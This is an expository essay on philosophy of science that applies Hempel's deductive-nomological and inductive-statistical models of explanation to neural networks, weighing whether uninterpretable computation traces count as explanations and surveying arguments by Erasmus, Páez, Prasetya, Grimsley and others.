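# Explanation and understanding of AI systems whose computations no human can follow

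## Hempel's requirements and what it means that no one can follow a computation

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, into an output by a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. Most AI systems now in wide use are neural networks. Their makers can record every number in the calculation, but nobody can read that record and learn why a photograph got a particular label. Philosophers of science were debating what counts as an explanation long before anyone asked how to explain such an output, and most of them start from Carl Hempel's account, if only to criticize it.

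The philosopher Carl Hempel (1905–1997) took an approach that dominated the philosophy of science for two decades after 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*. The same encyclopedia's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reviews famous counterexamples to his account, but philosophers still debate explanation in its terms. Hempel required a scientific explanation to be testable and to give good grounds for expecting the thing it explains. Neither requirement refers to a reader, which raises the question of whether an explanation could meet both even if no human could follow it.

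### The covering-law model

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) began *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra room. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does.

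This little story contains statements of two kinds. Some describe the particular conditions: the tube is glass, mercury partly fills it, the water is hot. The others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Hempel and his co-author Paul Oppenheim called all these statements together the explanans, and called the sentence describing what happened the explanandum. They set the two out as an argument:

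```
C1, C2, ..., Ck     particular conditions  }
L1, L2, ..., Lr     general laws           }  explanans
-------------------------------------------
E                                             explanandum
```

The line stands for logical deduction. Hempel later called such an argument a deductive-nomological (D-N) explanation, from the Greek *nomos*, law. The name "covering law" came from a critic, the philosopher William Dray, as Hempel acknowledged in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962). The covering-law model, in the broad sense, is the view that to explain an event is to derive it, with certainty or high probability, from laws and particular conditions.

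A sound D-N explanation must meet four conditions. First, the explanandum must follow from the explanans. Without the premise that glass conducts heat poorly, the thermometer argument is no longer valid, because the remaining premises are consistent with the glass and mercury warming together and the column simply rising.

The explanans must also contain at least one law that the deduction needs. "The column dropped and then rose, therefore it dropped" is a valid argument but explains nothing. Hempel made the same point with soap bubbles in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). A law must also be more than a generalization that happens to be true. Hempel's example of a generalization that isn't a law is "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald." Even if true, it gives no reason to think that another man would be bald if he joined the board, whereas we can infer from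 the law of thermal expansion what an unheated gas would have done if heated. Anyone who studies an AI system by sampling its behavior has to distinguish these two kinds of generalization. If every picture in a batch that showed grass was labelled "cow", that might be a law of the network or only a fact about the batch.

The explanans must also have empirical content, meaning that it can be tested, at least in principle, by experiment or observation. Hempel and Oppenheim noted that deducibility already implies this condition. The explanandum describes something observable and the explanans entails it, so the explanans has at least one observable consequence. They listed testability separately only because some explanations proposed in the natural and social sciences violate it.

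The event that prompted the question is not much of a test of a D-N explanation, but the explanation's laws also cover other cases, which can test it further. Hempel gave the example of Torricelli, who wanted to know why a lift pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. Torricelli proposed that the weight of the surrounding air pushes the water up. If so, mercury, which is about 14 times as heavy as water, should stop at 34/14 feet, a little under two and a half, and it did. The column should also shrink as one climbs a mountain, and Pascal's brother-in-law found that it did when he carried a barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme. Such tests are never quite conclusive because, as the course notes *Testing hypotheses (cont.)* explain, a hypothesis yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions. When the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or an assumption may be false. Likewise,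 if an explanation of a network's behavior predicts the wrong label, the explanation may be false, or the experimenter may have changed something else in the picture.

Finally, the statements in the explanans must be true, not merely well supported. If support were enough, we would have to say that an explanation was correct while the evidence favored it and stopped being correct when the evidence turned against it, which is not how people talk. By 1962 Hempel thought this defense rather weak, and he distinguished true explanations from those that the evidence at a given time confirms. He also used the term "potential explanation" for an argument that has the right form whether or not its premises are true, such as phlogiston theory's explanations of burning.

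Few everyday explanations meet all these requirements. Suppose someone explains that a car overturned because a tire blew out at speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, since the explanation omits most of the conditions and all of the laws. Hempel and Oppenheim considered such explanations incomplete, though they could indicate where to look for the rest. "The network called it a cow because of the grass" is incomplete in the same way until someone supplies the missing conditions and laws.

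The model also requires the person asking to specify what needs explaining. Hempel pointed out that a request to explain the aurora borealis has no clear meaning until one says which fact about it is puzzling, for instance that it appears mostly at high latitudes. Similarly, a request to explain an AI system needs a specific question, such as "Why did the network put this image in class c?"

### When the law is statistical

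Much good science has no exceptionless laws. Suppose John Jones has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Penicillin cures most such infections but not all, so his infection and treatment don't guarantee his recovery. Hempel called the explanation in such a case inductive-statistical (I-S). Its premises are that Jones has the infection and takes the drug, and that p(R, S·P), the probability of recovery among people who do both, is close to 1. Hempel insisted that Jones's recovery is highly probable only *relative to those premises*, because the probability changes with the evidence one starts from.

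Hempel wrote that the probability must be fairly close to 1, but he declined to name a minimum because any figure, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. He concluded that the law "a fair coin lands heads half the time" cannot explain why one toss came up heads, which some people find hard to accept. The same law can explain why 10,000 tosses gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because that result has a probability above 0.95.

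Unlike deductive explanations in the D-N model, statistical explanations with true premises can support both an event and its absence. Suppose Jones's strain of the bacterium resists penicillin. The chance of recovery with that strain is small, so an argument like the one above, with equally true premises, makes it nearly certain that he does not recover. Similarly, suppose someone at Stanford explains a warm, sunny November 27 by noting that 95 percent of November days there are warm and sunny. But the day before was cold and rainy, and only 20 percent of the days that follow such days are warm and sunny. It seems we could have explained the weather whether or not it was warm and sunny.

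Hempel's remedy was the requirement of maximal specificity. Let K be everything that science accepts at the time. An I-S explanation places a case b in a class F and cites the probability r of outcome G within F. If K and the premises together imply that b also belongs to a narrower class within F, they must also imply that the probability of G in that narrower class is r. In practice, the explanation must use the narrowest class that makes a difference to the probability of G. If K includes the fact that Jones's strain is resistant, the explanation may not leave it out.

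Under the rule, an explanation need not include every known fact. Ten milligrams of radon, with a half-life of 3.82 days, will almost certainly have shrunk to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams after 7.64 days. The explanation can leave out the sample's temperature, even if we know it, because temperature does not affect the decay. But if somebody weighed the sample an hour before the end and found 2.7 milligrams, that measurement matters, and the half-life alone no longer explains the final weight.

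Hempel had to make an exception for probabilities that are theorems of mathematics. K includes the fact that Jones recovered, so it places him in the class of treated patients who recovered, where the probability of recovery is trivially 1. Without the exception, classes like this would disqualify every statistical explanation of an event known to have happened.

Whether an I-S explanation is acceptable depends on K, which changes as research goes on. Hempel accepted this and called it the epistemic relativity of statistical explanation. So even in his strict framework, one kind of explanation depends on what people know, though it depends on the knowledge of a whole science at a given time, not on what any one reader can take in.

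### From prediction to expectability

In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its explanans, the laws and conditions it cites, could have served to predict the event "if taken account of in time". They held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we know the event happened and look for the laws and conditions, or have the laws and conditions and derive the event before it happens.

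Critics attacked this symmetry, and in 1965 Hempel split it into two claims. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, which is nearly trivial for D-N explanations because their premises imply the event. He conceded that the converse, that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation, was open to question. For example, experiments may give excellent reason to believe that the electrical resistance of metals rises with temperature, but without a law or theoretical principle they don't explain why.

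His better illustration comes from Galileo. A character in one of Galileo's dialogues has heard from gunners that a cannon shoots farthest when they raise it to 45 degrees. The gunners were right, but Galileo derived the angle from general laws of motion. From the same laws he also derived that two shots aimed equally far above and below 45 degrees have the same range, which perhaps no gunner had ever noticed. Much of the argument about AI concerns when knowledge like the gunners', which allows prediction but doesn't explain, is enough.

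Hempel based the claim he kept on a more general condition, the requirement of expectability. Under this requirement, any rationally acceptable answer to "Why did X occur?" must give information showing that X "was to be expected", either with certainty or at least with reasonable probability. He added that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the case of the metals shows.

In his textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), Hempel reduced the conditions to two, which the course notes *Hempel on Explanation* (2019) quote from a reprint. Explanatory relevance requires that the information offered give "good grounds for believing" that the phenomenon did or does occur. Testability requires that the statements making up the explanation be "capable of empirical test". Good grounds for believing something need not explain it. In the notes' example, the red shift in the light of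 distant galaxies is a good reason to believe that they are receding, but it does not explain why.

Over those eighteen years, Hempel replaced the requirement of strict deduction with one of good grounds, which allows statistical explanations. He also made testability, previously a corollary, one of only two requirements. There is a logical reason for this second change, whether or not Hempel had it in mind. In the 1948 account, testability follows from deducibility because the explanans entails the explanandum. A statistical explanans does not entail the event it explains, so testability has to be a separate requirement.

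Hempel's phrase "was to be expected" never referred to a particular person's expectation. Whether an explanans gives good grounds for expecting an event depends on how its sentences relate to the sentence describing the event, not on whether any living person has drawn the conclusion or could draw it. The distinction makes no difference when explaining a thermometer, because anyone can follow the argument.

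### A computation that no one can follow

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total on, usually after a simple adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. The last layer's numbers are the output. In an image classifier, these are scores, one for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little, over many examples, until the outputs improve.

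A small network for reading handwritten digits might have 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), a middle layer of 100 units and ten outputs. It has 79,400 weights, so processing an image requires 79,400 multiplications. A person doing one per second by hand would need about 22 hours. If a language model uses a hundred billion weights for each word or piece of a word, the same person would need more than three thousand years for each one.

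After 22 hours, the person with the pencil has the complete computation trace, which contains every value the network computes on that image. She has checked each step and knows that the answer is "7", but she very likely has no idea why it is a 7 and not a 1. The length of the computation is therefore only part of the difficulty.

The usual term for her situation is epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who worked on computer simulations, defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. He called it essentially opaque if she could not know them, given the kind of creature she is. A claim that a network is opaque should therefore specify to whom and when. It may be opaque to a doctor and less so to the engineer who trained it, or opaque this year and not next. Not knowing an element makes a process opaque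 only if that element is relevant. Nobody needs to follow the molecules in a thermometer, because the laws of expansion explain its readings without them.

People may be unable to follow a computation for at least three different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

People may be unable to follow a computation simply because it has too many steps. A program that sorts ten million names makes more comparisons than anyone could read, but each one is trivial, and the whole computation can be accurately described as putting the names in order. In such cases, a summary can replace reading the steps, provided a proof or a machine check shows that the summary is right.

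The computation may also depend on concepts that people do not have. One of Hempel's statistical examples explains why about 75 percent of the offspring of certain hybrid pea plants have red flowers. The argument is short, but a reader without the concept of a gene could not follow it, and a summary using only words that reader already knew would not help. Someone has to find the concept and teach it to the reader. If a network's weights track a pattern in proteins or chess positions that no one has named, explaining the computation is more like teaching genetics than shortening a long document.

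The hardest case is a computation with no description much shorter than itself, like a table of random digits. Such strings are common because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, and fewer than one string of bits in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. If some part of a network were like that, such as a store of memorized cases, neither summary nor teaching would make it understandable. People could still run it, test it, and describe statistically how it tends to behave. Trained networks are surely not entirely random tables, since they do well on inputs they have never met, but how much of any given network resists shortening is an empirical question.

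In practice, people may be unable to follow a computation for several of these reasons at once, and they can't tell which from their confusion alone. A research program that assumes the wrong reason will waste its effort. For example, better summaries won't help if people lack the concepts they need, and a search for a hidden concept will fail if the computation is only a list of memorized exceptions.

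In the D-N schema, the trace's input and weights are the particular conditions. The general part is the rule that each unit follows, plus the claim that the chip really carries out the rule. The label follows by deduction, so it was to be expected with certainty, and anyone with a computer can check the deduction. On the face of it, the trace satisfies Hempel's requirements better than almost anything in biology, even though no person can follow it. One might object that the rule is arithmetic rather than a law of nature, though the claim about the chip is surely empirical.

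Hempel's statistical model also pushes toward the full trace if its requirement of maximal specificity is read strictly. Suppose someone explains a correct diagnosis by saying that the network gets 95 percent of such scans right and that this was such a scan. Hempel took K to be closed under logical implication, so it contains everything that follows from what science accepts, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Once the weights and the scan are on file, K arguably implies this output, and an explanation that stops at 95 percent has left something out. Hempel was idealizing, and for penicillin and radon the idealization does little harm.

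### Explaining the system and explaining the world

Discussions of AI tend to confuse several things that Hempel's examples distinguish, including explanation and understanding. An explanation is a set of statements, while understanding is a person's grasp of why something happens. *Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu 2021) attributes to Hempel the view that whether someone understands an event through an explanation depends on her beliefs and abilities. It also attributes to him the view that the quality of the explanation does not, just as a proof can be valid even if a student can't follow it. Hempel also held that explanation aims at understanding, which seems inconsistent with the other two views. Hu resolves this by judging explanations by the understanding they would give "ideal scientists". Hu quotes Hempel's 1966 book, which describes this understanding as "an objective kind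 of insight", meaning that one sees the event as an instance of a general pattern rather than merely feeling that it is familiar.

Prediction is also different, as the example of the gunners shows. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system works, with whatever tools they have. The research field that tries to increase it has the same name. A network may have a good explanation in Hempel's sense but very little interpretability.

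A more troublesome confusion is between explaining an AI system's output and explaining the event it predicts. Suppose a network reads hospital records and correctly predicts that Jones will recover. The answer to why the network gave that output will be about inputs and weights, while the answer to why Jones recovered will be about penicillin and bacteria. The network is at most an instrument for answering the second question.

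Hempel distinguished why-questions that ask for an explanation of a fact from those that ask only for reasons to believe it. If someone announces that a hurricane will turn out to sea and we ask why, we want evidence, since the hurricane has not turned yet. When a network with a good record predicts that Jones will recover, the prediction is a reason to believe that he will, just as the red shift is a reason to believe that the galaxies are receding. The prediction alone does not explain why he will recover.

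Explaining the network's prediction and explaining Jones's recovery are separate tasks, and progress on one may not bring progress on the other. Researchers might work out exactly how the network reached its prediction and find that it relied on the code for Jones's ward, because the hospital happens to put its milder cases there. That would be a good explanation of the output, since it would be true and testable and would let us predict what the network would do with the next patient's record. It would not explain the recovery, because moving a patient to that ward would not cure an infection.

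## The philosophical argument over whether the requirements still apply

If a computation trace meets Hempel's requirements, every output of every neural network already has a scientific explanation, whether or not anyone can follow it. Some philosophers accept that conclusion. Others think the trace must fail one of the requirements, or that Hempel left out a necessary one.

### The indefeasibility thesis

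*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the fullest defense of the conclusion. The paper is about medical AI, where many people assumed that accuracy comes at the expense of explainability, because accurate networks are complex and complex networks supposedly have no explanation. If we can trust only what we can explain, making a system more accurate makes it harder to trust. Erasmus and colleagues found this odd, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favor.

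Their answer is the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. For example, a steel ball bearing moves across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it. A simple D-N explanation cites the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that the magnet is there. A longer argument replaces that law with several more detailed ones, about magnetic force and motion, that together imply it, and adds the distance to the magnet and the friction of the table. Whatever followed from the old premises still follows from the new ones, and adding more laws doesn't make any of them less lawlike. So if all the premises are true, the longer argument is also a D-N explanation. One could repeat this step a million times and still have an explanation.

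They argue the same for I-S explanations and for two later accounts. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. The "new mechanists" hold that it means describing the parts and activities that regularly produce the event, and adding parts to a mechanism does not stop it from being a mechanism.

Erasmus and colleagues say that complexity does harm understanding. Most philosophers who write on the subject agree that understanding an event requires having an explanation of it and also meeting a further condition that depends on the person, such as being able to grasp the explanation. Someone can therefore explain an event without understanding it, as students often do while they are learning. Erasmus and colleagues call the remedy "interpretation", by which they mean turning an explanation into a more understandable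 one.

The thesis is weaker than it may sound. Its defenders admit that a very long explanation may be a bad one. Their argument also starts with an explanation and makes it longer, so it can't show that a given network has one, and for that they need something like the trace.

### The mammography network

Their main example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to judge the density of breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers and sorts mammograms into four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. The researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, tested it on 8,977 others and then tried it in the clinic. It matched the experts' assessments at these rates:

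| | Four categories | Dense or not dense |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 77% | 87% |
| Clinic | 90% | 94% |

To explain one label by the D-N model, Erasmus and colleagues would list the network's weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that assigns the image its most probable category. The label follows from these premises. The explanation works equally well whether or not experts agree with the label. If the network labels a scan "dense" and the radiologists call it "scattered", the explanation still shows that "dense" was certain to result. But it can't show why the label was a mistake, if it was one, because the premises include nothing about the radiologists or the patient's tissue.

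They instead use the I-S model to explain why the network is accurate, with details of the training process as the statistical laws. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects that Hempel designed the model for individual events and that nobody has said how details of training could become a statistical law. An explanation closer to Hempel's would be that the network matches the experts on 94 percent of scans in the clinic, this scan came from the clinic, and so a match was to be expected. Páez thinks this adds nothing, because it only restates that the network is reliable, which the hospital had to know before using it.

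On Hempel's account, the same premises can't explain the remaining 6 percent of cases, because they give a mismatch a probability of only 0.06. In the four-category test, mismatches made up 23 percent, or about 2,000 mammograms. We might try to explain a mismatch by placing the scan in a narrower class. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the network matches the experts on only 40 percent of scans near the border between two categories. A mismatch on such a scan then has a probability of 0.6, which is higher but still not close to 1. We also lose the explanation of the borderline scans that did match, because the probability of a match falls from 0.94 to 0.4.

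So adding a true and relevant premise can make an I-S explanation fail, as happened when we learned that Jones's infection resisted penicillin. Erasmus and colleagues accept that new facts can change the probability, but reply that the premises still bear inductively on the conclusion, so the explanation still holds but is less successful. Hempel could not have given this reply, because he required the probability to be high. The indefeasibility thesis therefore holds for D-N explanations but not for I-S explanations as Hempel defined them. In practice this may not matter much for a trained image classifier, which always gives the same output for the same input. Anyone who has the weights can keep narrowing the class until it contains only this scan, at which point the statistical explanation is the same as the trace.

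### A network with two inputs

A trace of the mammography network would fill a library shelf, but some networks are small enough to print. Let ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit") be the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. A network takes two numbers, a and b, computes

y = ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a),

and answers "a is larger" when y is positive. It has two middle units, one for each ReLU, and an output unit that subtracts the second from the first. For a = 2 and b = 1, the trace makes the following D-N argument:

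```
C1   The inputs are a = 2 and b = 1.
C2   Unit 1 has weight +1 on a and -1 on b.
C3   Unit 2 has weight -1 on a and +1 on b.
C4   The output unit has weight +1 on unit 1 and -1 on unit 2.
L1   Every middle unit outputs ReLU of its weighted sum.
L2   The output unit outputs its weighted sum, y.
L3   Whenever y is positive, the device answers "a is larger".
--------------------------------------------------------------
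     Unit 1 outputs ReLU(2 - 1) = ReLU(1)  = 1.
     Unit 2 outputs ReLU(1 - 2) = ReLU(-1) = 0.
     y = 1 - 0 = 1, which is positive.
E    The device answers "a is larger".
```

A much shorter explanation uses the law y = a − b, which holds for every input. If a is at least as large as b, unit 1 outputs a − b and unit 2 outputs 0, so y = a − b. If a is smaller, unit 1 outputs 0 and unit 2 outputs b − a, so y = 0 − (b − a) = a − b. For a = 5 and b = 7, the law gives y = −2, so the device does not answer "a is larger".

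Both arguments let us expect the output with certainty. Strictly speaking, the law covers no more cases than the trace, because the trace's premises about weights and units also determine the answer for any other pair of inputs, such as 5 and 7, once we change C1. With the law, though, we no longer have to run the network. Anyone can see from y = a − b that adding ten to both inputs leaves the output unchanged and that swapping them reverses its sign. The philosopher Henk de Regt, whom Erasmus and colleagues cite, uses roughly this test for whether a theory is intelligible to a scientist. She must be able to recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

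The law also leaves out the middle units. It would be just as true of a network that had none and computed a − b directly. If unit 2 broke and always output zero, the real device would give y = 0 for inputs 5 and 7, which we can work out from C1 to C4 but not from the law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. The one-line law is only behaviorally faithful.

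Most networks do not reduce to a single formula as the small one did. Each middle unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off, and for any fixed pattern of ons and offs the output is a simple linear formula. In the small network, the two patterns happened to give the same formula. A digit reader with 100 middle units can have up to 2^100 patterns (about 10^30), each with its own formula. If no simpler rule covers them all, the shortest complete law may be the list of weights itself.

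The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, argues that this is always the case. She says an explanation completely faithful to a model would be the model itself, so explanations "must be wrong". The two-input network shows that this claim is too strong, because y = a − b is shorter than the network and never wrong about its output. But she may well be right about most large networks. Erasmus and colleagues report that when researchers try to imitate a useful network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that people find easier to read, the tree tends to be very large. Pruning the tree makes it match the network less closely.

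### Whether the trace contains a law

Erasmus and colleagues treat the description of how the weights produce the output as the lawlike part of the explanation. Páez thinks this alone refutes their account. Hempel said a law cannot be equivalent to a finite list of statements about particular things, and the weights of one network are such a list. The weights come from one training set and serve one purpose.

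He is right about the weights, but the argument is easy to repair. The weights can be listed among the particular conditions, as in C2 to C4 above, just as a planet's mass would be in an explanation of its orbit. The rule for units and the claim about the chip are still general, since they cover cases nobody has examined and imply what the chip would have done with other numbers.

The status of y = a − b is less clear. It mentions one device, which makes it look like a particular fact, but it supports inferences about inputs that the device has never received. Hempel's critics and defenders face the same question about laws that mention the earth. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of an "Earthly Law of Gravitation", which is Newton's law restricted to pairs of bodies that include the earth. It follows from a law that doesn't mention any particular planet. Likewise, y = a − b follows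 from the general rule for units together with three facts about weights. I-S explanations and rough summaries of behavior have no such derivation, so they are closer to the generalization about the bald school board. Páez wavers on this point. Earlier in the same chapter, he describes machine learning models as "akin to a law of nature" because each one covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs.

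The laws in the repaired argument are too general. The same rules explain why the network labelled this scan "dense" and why it labelled the next one "fatty", and the law about the chip would appear in the explanation of anything that any program does on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want laws that are more specific than these but more general than a description of a single network's weights. They count an explanation as lawful if it appeals to universal principles about neural networks, and they find that current methods of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal parts, often neglect such principles. A principle about how networks of a certain kind come to represent tissue density would explain more than the multiplication rule does.

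### Testing and expecting without a reader

Hempel required only that an explanation be testable in principle, and he did not require that a person carry out the test unaided. A trace of the computation meets this standard. If someone had copied the wrong file of weights, or the chip had made an error, a second computer working from the trace would predict a different output from the one we observe. The test should use a second computer because a machine that both derives the prediction and produces the output may make the same error twice.

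Anyone can check a single step of a network's derivation, since each step is a multiplication or an addition, though no one can check the whole derivation by hand. Erasmus and colleagues compare such derivations to Georges Gonthier's computer-checked proof that four colors are enough for any map, which is also too long to hold in mind. A network's derivation is simpler in kind, because it needs only arithmetic.

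Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a network cannot produce a D-N explanation because training fits it to examples without any theory that we could falsify. This seems right if the question is why an animal is a tiger, since the network has no zoological theory. But the question here is why the network answered "tiger", and the statements about weights and chips that answer this question can turn out to be false.

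The trace must also be true, and Páez doubts that anyone can verify this. Many different settings of the weights predict equally well, so he concludes that we can't know which setting produced an output. For example, swapping the two middle units of the small network, along with their weights, would not change its answers. But the developers can read the weights in a file, so they don't have to infer them from the answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that no natural science has such exact observations. The objection does apply to a hospital that buys access to a network without seeing its weights, because the hospital can't check the explanation, though that doesn't make the explanation any less true.

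It is harder to say for whom the output was to be expected, because Hempel's definition doesn't specify anyone. One possible answer is the ideal scientists Hu describes, who were puzzled to begin with and can tell whether each statement in the explanans is true, see whether the explanandum follows, and apply the general statements to other cases. Real people can fall short in any of these ways without making the explanation worse.

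If ideal scientists have unlimited memory, they can follow the trace and it is a good explanation, but if they are only very well-trained human beings, it is not. Hu's examples involve people who lack some belief or training, such as someone who can't follow Einstein's account of the photoelectric effect but could in principle study and catch up. No amount of study would let a person hold in mind the roughly eleven million weights of a standard network of the mammography design. Hempel's comparison with mathematical proof suggests that ideal scientists have unlimited memory, because a proof is valid however long it is.

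Even an ideal scientist who searched the mammography trace for the general pattern behind the label would find multiplication and addition. She might also notice a pattern involving breast tissue, but she would have found it herself, since it isn't among the premises. Hu distinguishes the ideal goal of explanation from the practical goal of helping real people understand. The trace arguably meets the ideal goal, at least in a thin sense, but it fails the practical one for nearly everyone.

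### The classic counterexamples

Philosophers had objections to the covering-law model long before anyone applied it to AI, and a computation trace inherits some of them.

Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole is the best-known counterexample to the deductive-nomological (D-N) model. Given the height of a pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the length of the pole's shadow. We can also deduce the height from the length of the shadow. Both deductions fit the model, but few people would say that the pole is ten meters tall because its shadow is a certain length.

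The two-input network has the same problem. We can deduce that a = 2 from y = 1, b = 1 and the law y = a − b, but a was 2 because somebody typed it, not because of what the network then computed. Hu thinks Hempel would have defended the backward argument. Hempel discussed the similar case of deducing a pendulum's length from its period, and suggested that people reject such explanations only because they are used to causal ones. His suggestion is more plausible for a pendulum, whose length and period exist together, than for a network, whose inputs come first. A simple fix is to allow only premises about earlier stages of the computation. This is easier for networks than for most things because the order of the steps is known, but it adds a condition to Hempel's model.

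Henry Kyburg's example of hexed salt concerns irrelevance. Someone casts a spell on some table salt, puts it in water, and explains that it dissolved because all hexed salt dissolves in water and this salt was hexed. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the hex had nothing to do with the salt dissolving. In Salmon's version, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Hu suggests that Hempel would have denied that the statement about men on the pill is a genuine law, but Hempel never managed to say what makes a law genuine. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises can make an explanation much worse without defeating it. They add that the complexity of accurate networks "is not irrelevant in this way".

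There is evidence against this last claim. Grimsley's *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* describes two experiments on attention layers, the parts of a network that are supposed to mark which words of a text matter most. In one, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace took a network that judges whether a film review is favorable and rearranged its attention weights so that a word like "was" appeared important instead of a word like "waste". The network gave the review the same score. In the other, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith deleted many of the attention nodes with the highest weights, again without changing the output. A trace of either network would include every attention value as a step in the deduction, even though quite different values would have led to the same result, and it would not show which steps, like the hex, made no difference.

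Michael Scriven's example of paresis, by contrast, suggests that an event can be explained even if it was not to be expected. Paresis is a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and most of them never do. If the mayor has paresis, his untreated syphilis seems to explain it. Hempel replied that this is no more an explanation than saying a man won the lottery because he bought a ticket.

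This objection applies to statistical explanations of a network's errors, but not to a trace, which makes the output certain. Suppose that the mammography network mislabels only blurred scans, but labels most blurred scans correctly. The blur then seems to explain an error, even though an error was unlikely on a blurred scan. That would be useful for an engineer to know, but on Hempel's account it isn't yet an explanation.

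### Whether complexity defeats unification

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya grants that the indefeasibility thesis is true on all four accounts of explanation that its proponents considered. But he thinks it is false on a fifth account that they omitted, Philip Kitcher's unificationist account.

Kitcher held that science explains by reusing a few patterns of argument to derive many different facts. Each pattern has blanks and instructions for filling them. In Newton's mechanics, the standard example, we fill in masses, positions and velocities, and the same few laws give us the paths of planets, the flight of cannonballs and the tides. A set of patterns unifies better if it covers more kinds of fact, contains fewer patterns and has stricter instructions. Strict instructions rule out patterns so loose that anything would fit them.

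Prasetya applies this to the mammography network. The instructions are strict, since only pixel values can fill the blanks. But the network covers only images of breast tissue, and it needs an enormous number of premises because every weight is one. It therefore does not unify, so on Kitcher's account it does not explain. This result does not depend on human limits, because an ideal scientist with unlimited memory would still find the trace disunified. Quantum mechanics is harder to learn than Newton's theory of gravity, and Prasetya says that this sort of difficulty does not count against it.

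Erasmus and Brunet (2022) give two answers in *Interpretability and Unification*. One is that a derivation from a less unified set is still an explanation, only a less impressive one.

Kitcher, however, accepted a derivation as an explanation only if it belongs to the set of derivations that unifies best. He used that restriction to exclude the derivations in the flagpole and hexed salt examples, which would count as explanations if less unified derivations were allowed.

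Their other answer is that unification is a standard for whole theories, not single explanations, and that AI research does have unifying methods. For example, the design behind the mammography network can also sort photographs into a thousand everyday categories. This answer is more promising, and it returns to the question of whether weights are laws or particular facts. Prasetya counts them as part of the pattern. If they are instead values we fill in, like the masses of planets, the pattern is only the rule for units, which is short and covers every network of this kind. Kitcher wanted to reduce the number of types of fact we must accept without explanation, and it is unclear whether eleven million weights count as one type or eleven million.

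### Causes and interventions

Grimsley doubts that causal accounts can explain deep networks. In James Woodward's influential version, we explain an outcome by finding what would change it. This requires "surgical" interventions, which alter one thing and leave the rest alone. Grimsley argues that the units of a deep network depend on one another too closely for such interventions.

This is mistaken as a claim about what is possible. We can set unit 2 of the small network to zero, leave unit 1 unchanged and recompute the output. A programmer can do the same to any unit in a large network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can intervene anywhere in a network, as precisely as they like. The difficulty is that there are far too many possible interventions for anyone to survey the results.

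Grimsley finds non-causal explanations, especially mathematical ones, more promising but still incomplete. People who ask how a network tells strawberries from bananas want to know about the fruit as well as the arithmetic, and a derivation of the output from the weights covers only the arithmetic. Grimsley concludes that existing accounts of explanation are at fault. The problem may instead be the question, since people who ask it want an explanation of both the output and its success.

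### Explanations for the people who use them

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that research should aim first at understanding. A physics student can hope to master the best explanations in her field, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist, and what helps the doctor may be useless to the parole officer. In the later chapter, Páez adds that understanding shows in what people can do. People who understand a system can say what would happen if things were different, and can often repair, improve or exploit it. By this standard, y = a − b gives more understanding than the trace, even though the trace contains more information.

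Hempel acknowledged such needs. Hu recalls Hempel's example of a man whose friend says that a teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch. The man asks how this was possible, because he believes that no metal melts at so low a temperature. The right answer, that some alloys do and the spoon was made of one, works because it corrects his particular mistake. A radiologist who sees the label "dense" on a scan that looks fatty to her is in a similar position, and she cannot learn from a list of weights which of her beliefs is wrong.

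Páez is also willing to drop the requirement that everything in an explanation be true, since scientists learn much from simplified models that are strictly false. The risk is that people may be satisfied with a story that has little to do with the system. Grimsley describes a project in which researchers asked people to explain their moves while playing the video game *Frogger*, and trained a network on the answers. That network then produced humanlike reasons for the moves of another network that played the game. The reasons sounded sensible, but they did not describe anything that had happened inside the game-playing network. A simplified model at least has to get something right about its subject. If usefulness includes answering what-if questions correctly, as Páez says, the *Frogger* explanations fail by his standard as well as by Hempel's.

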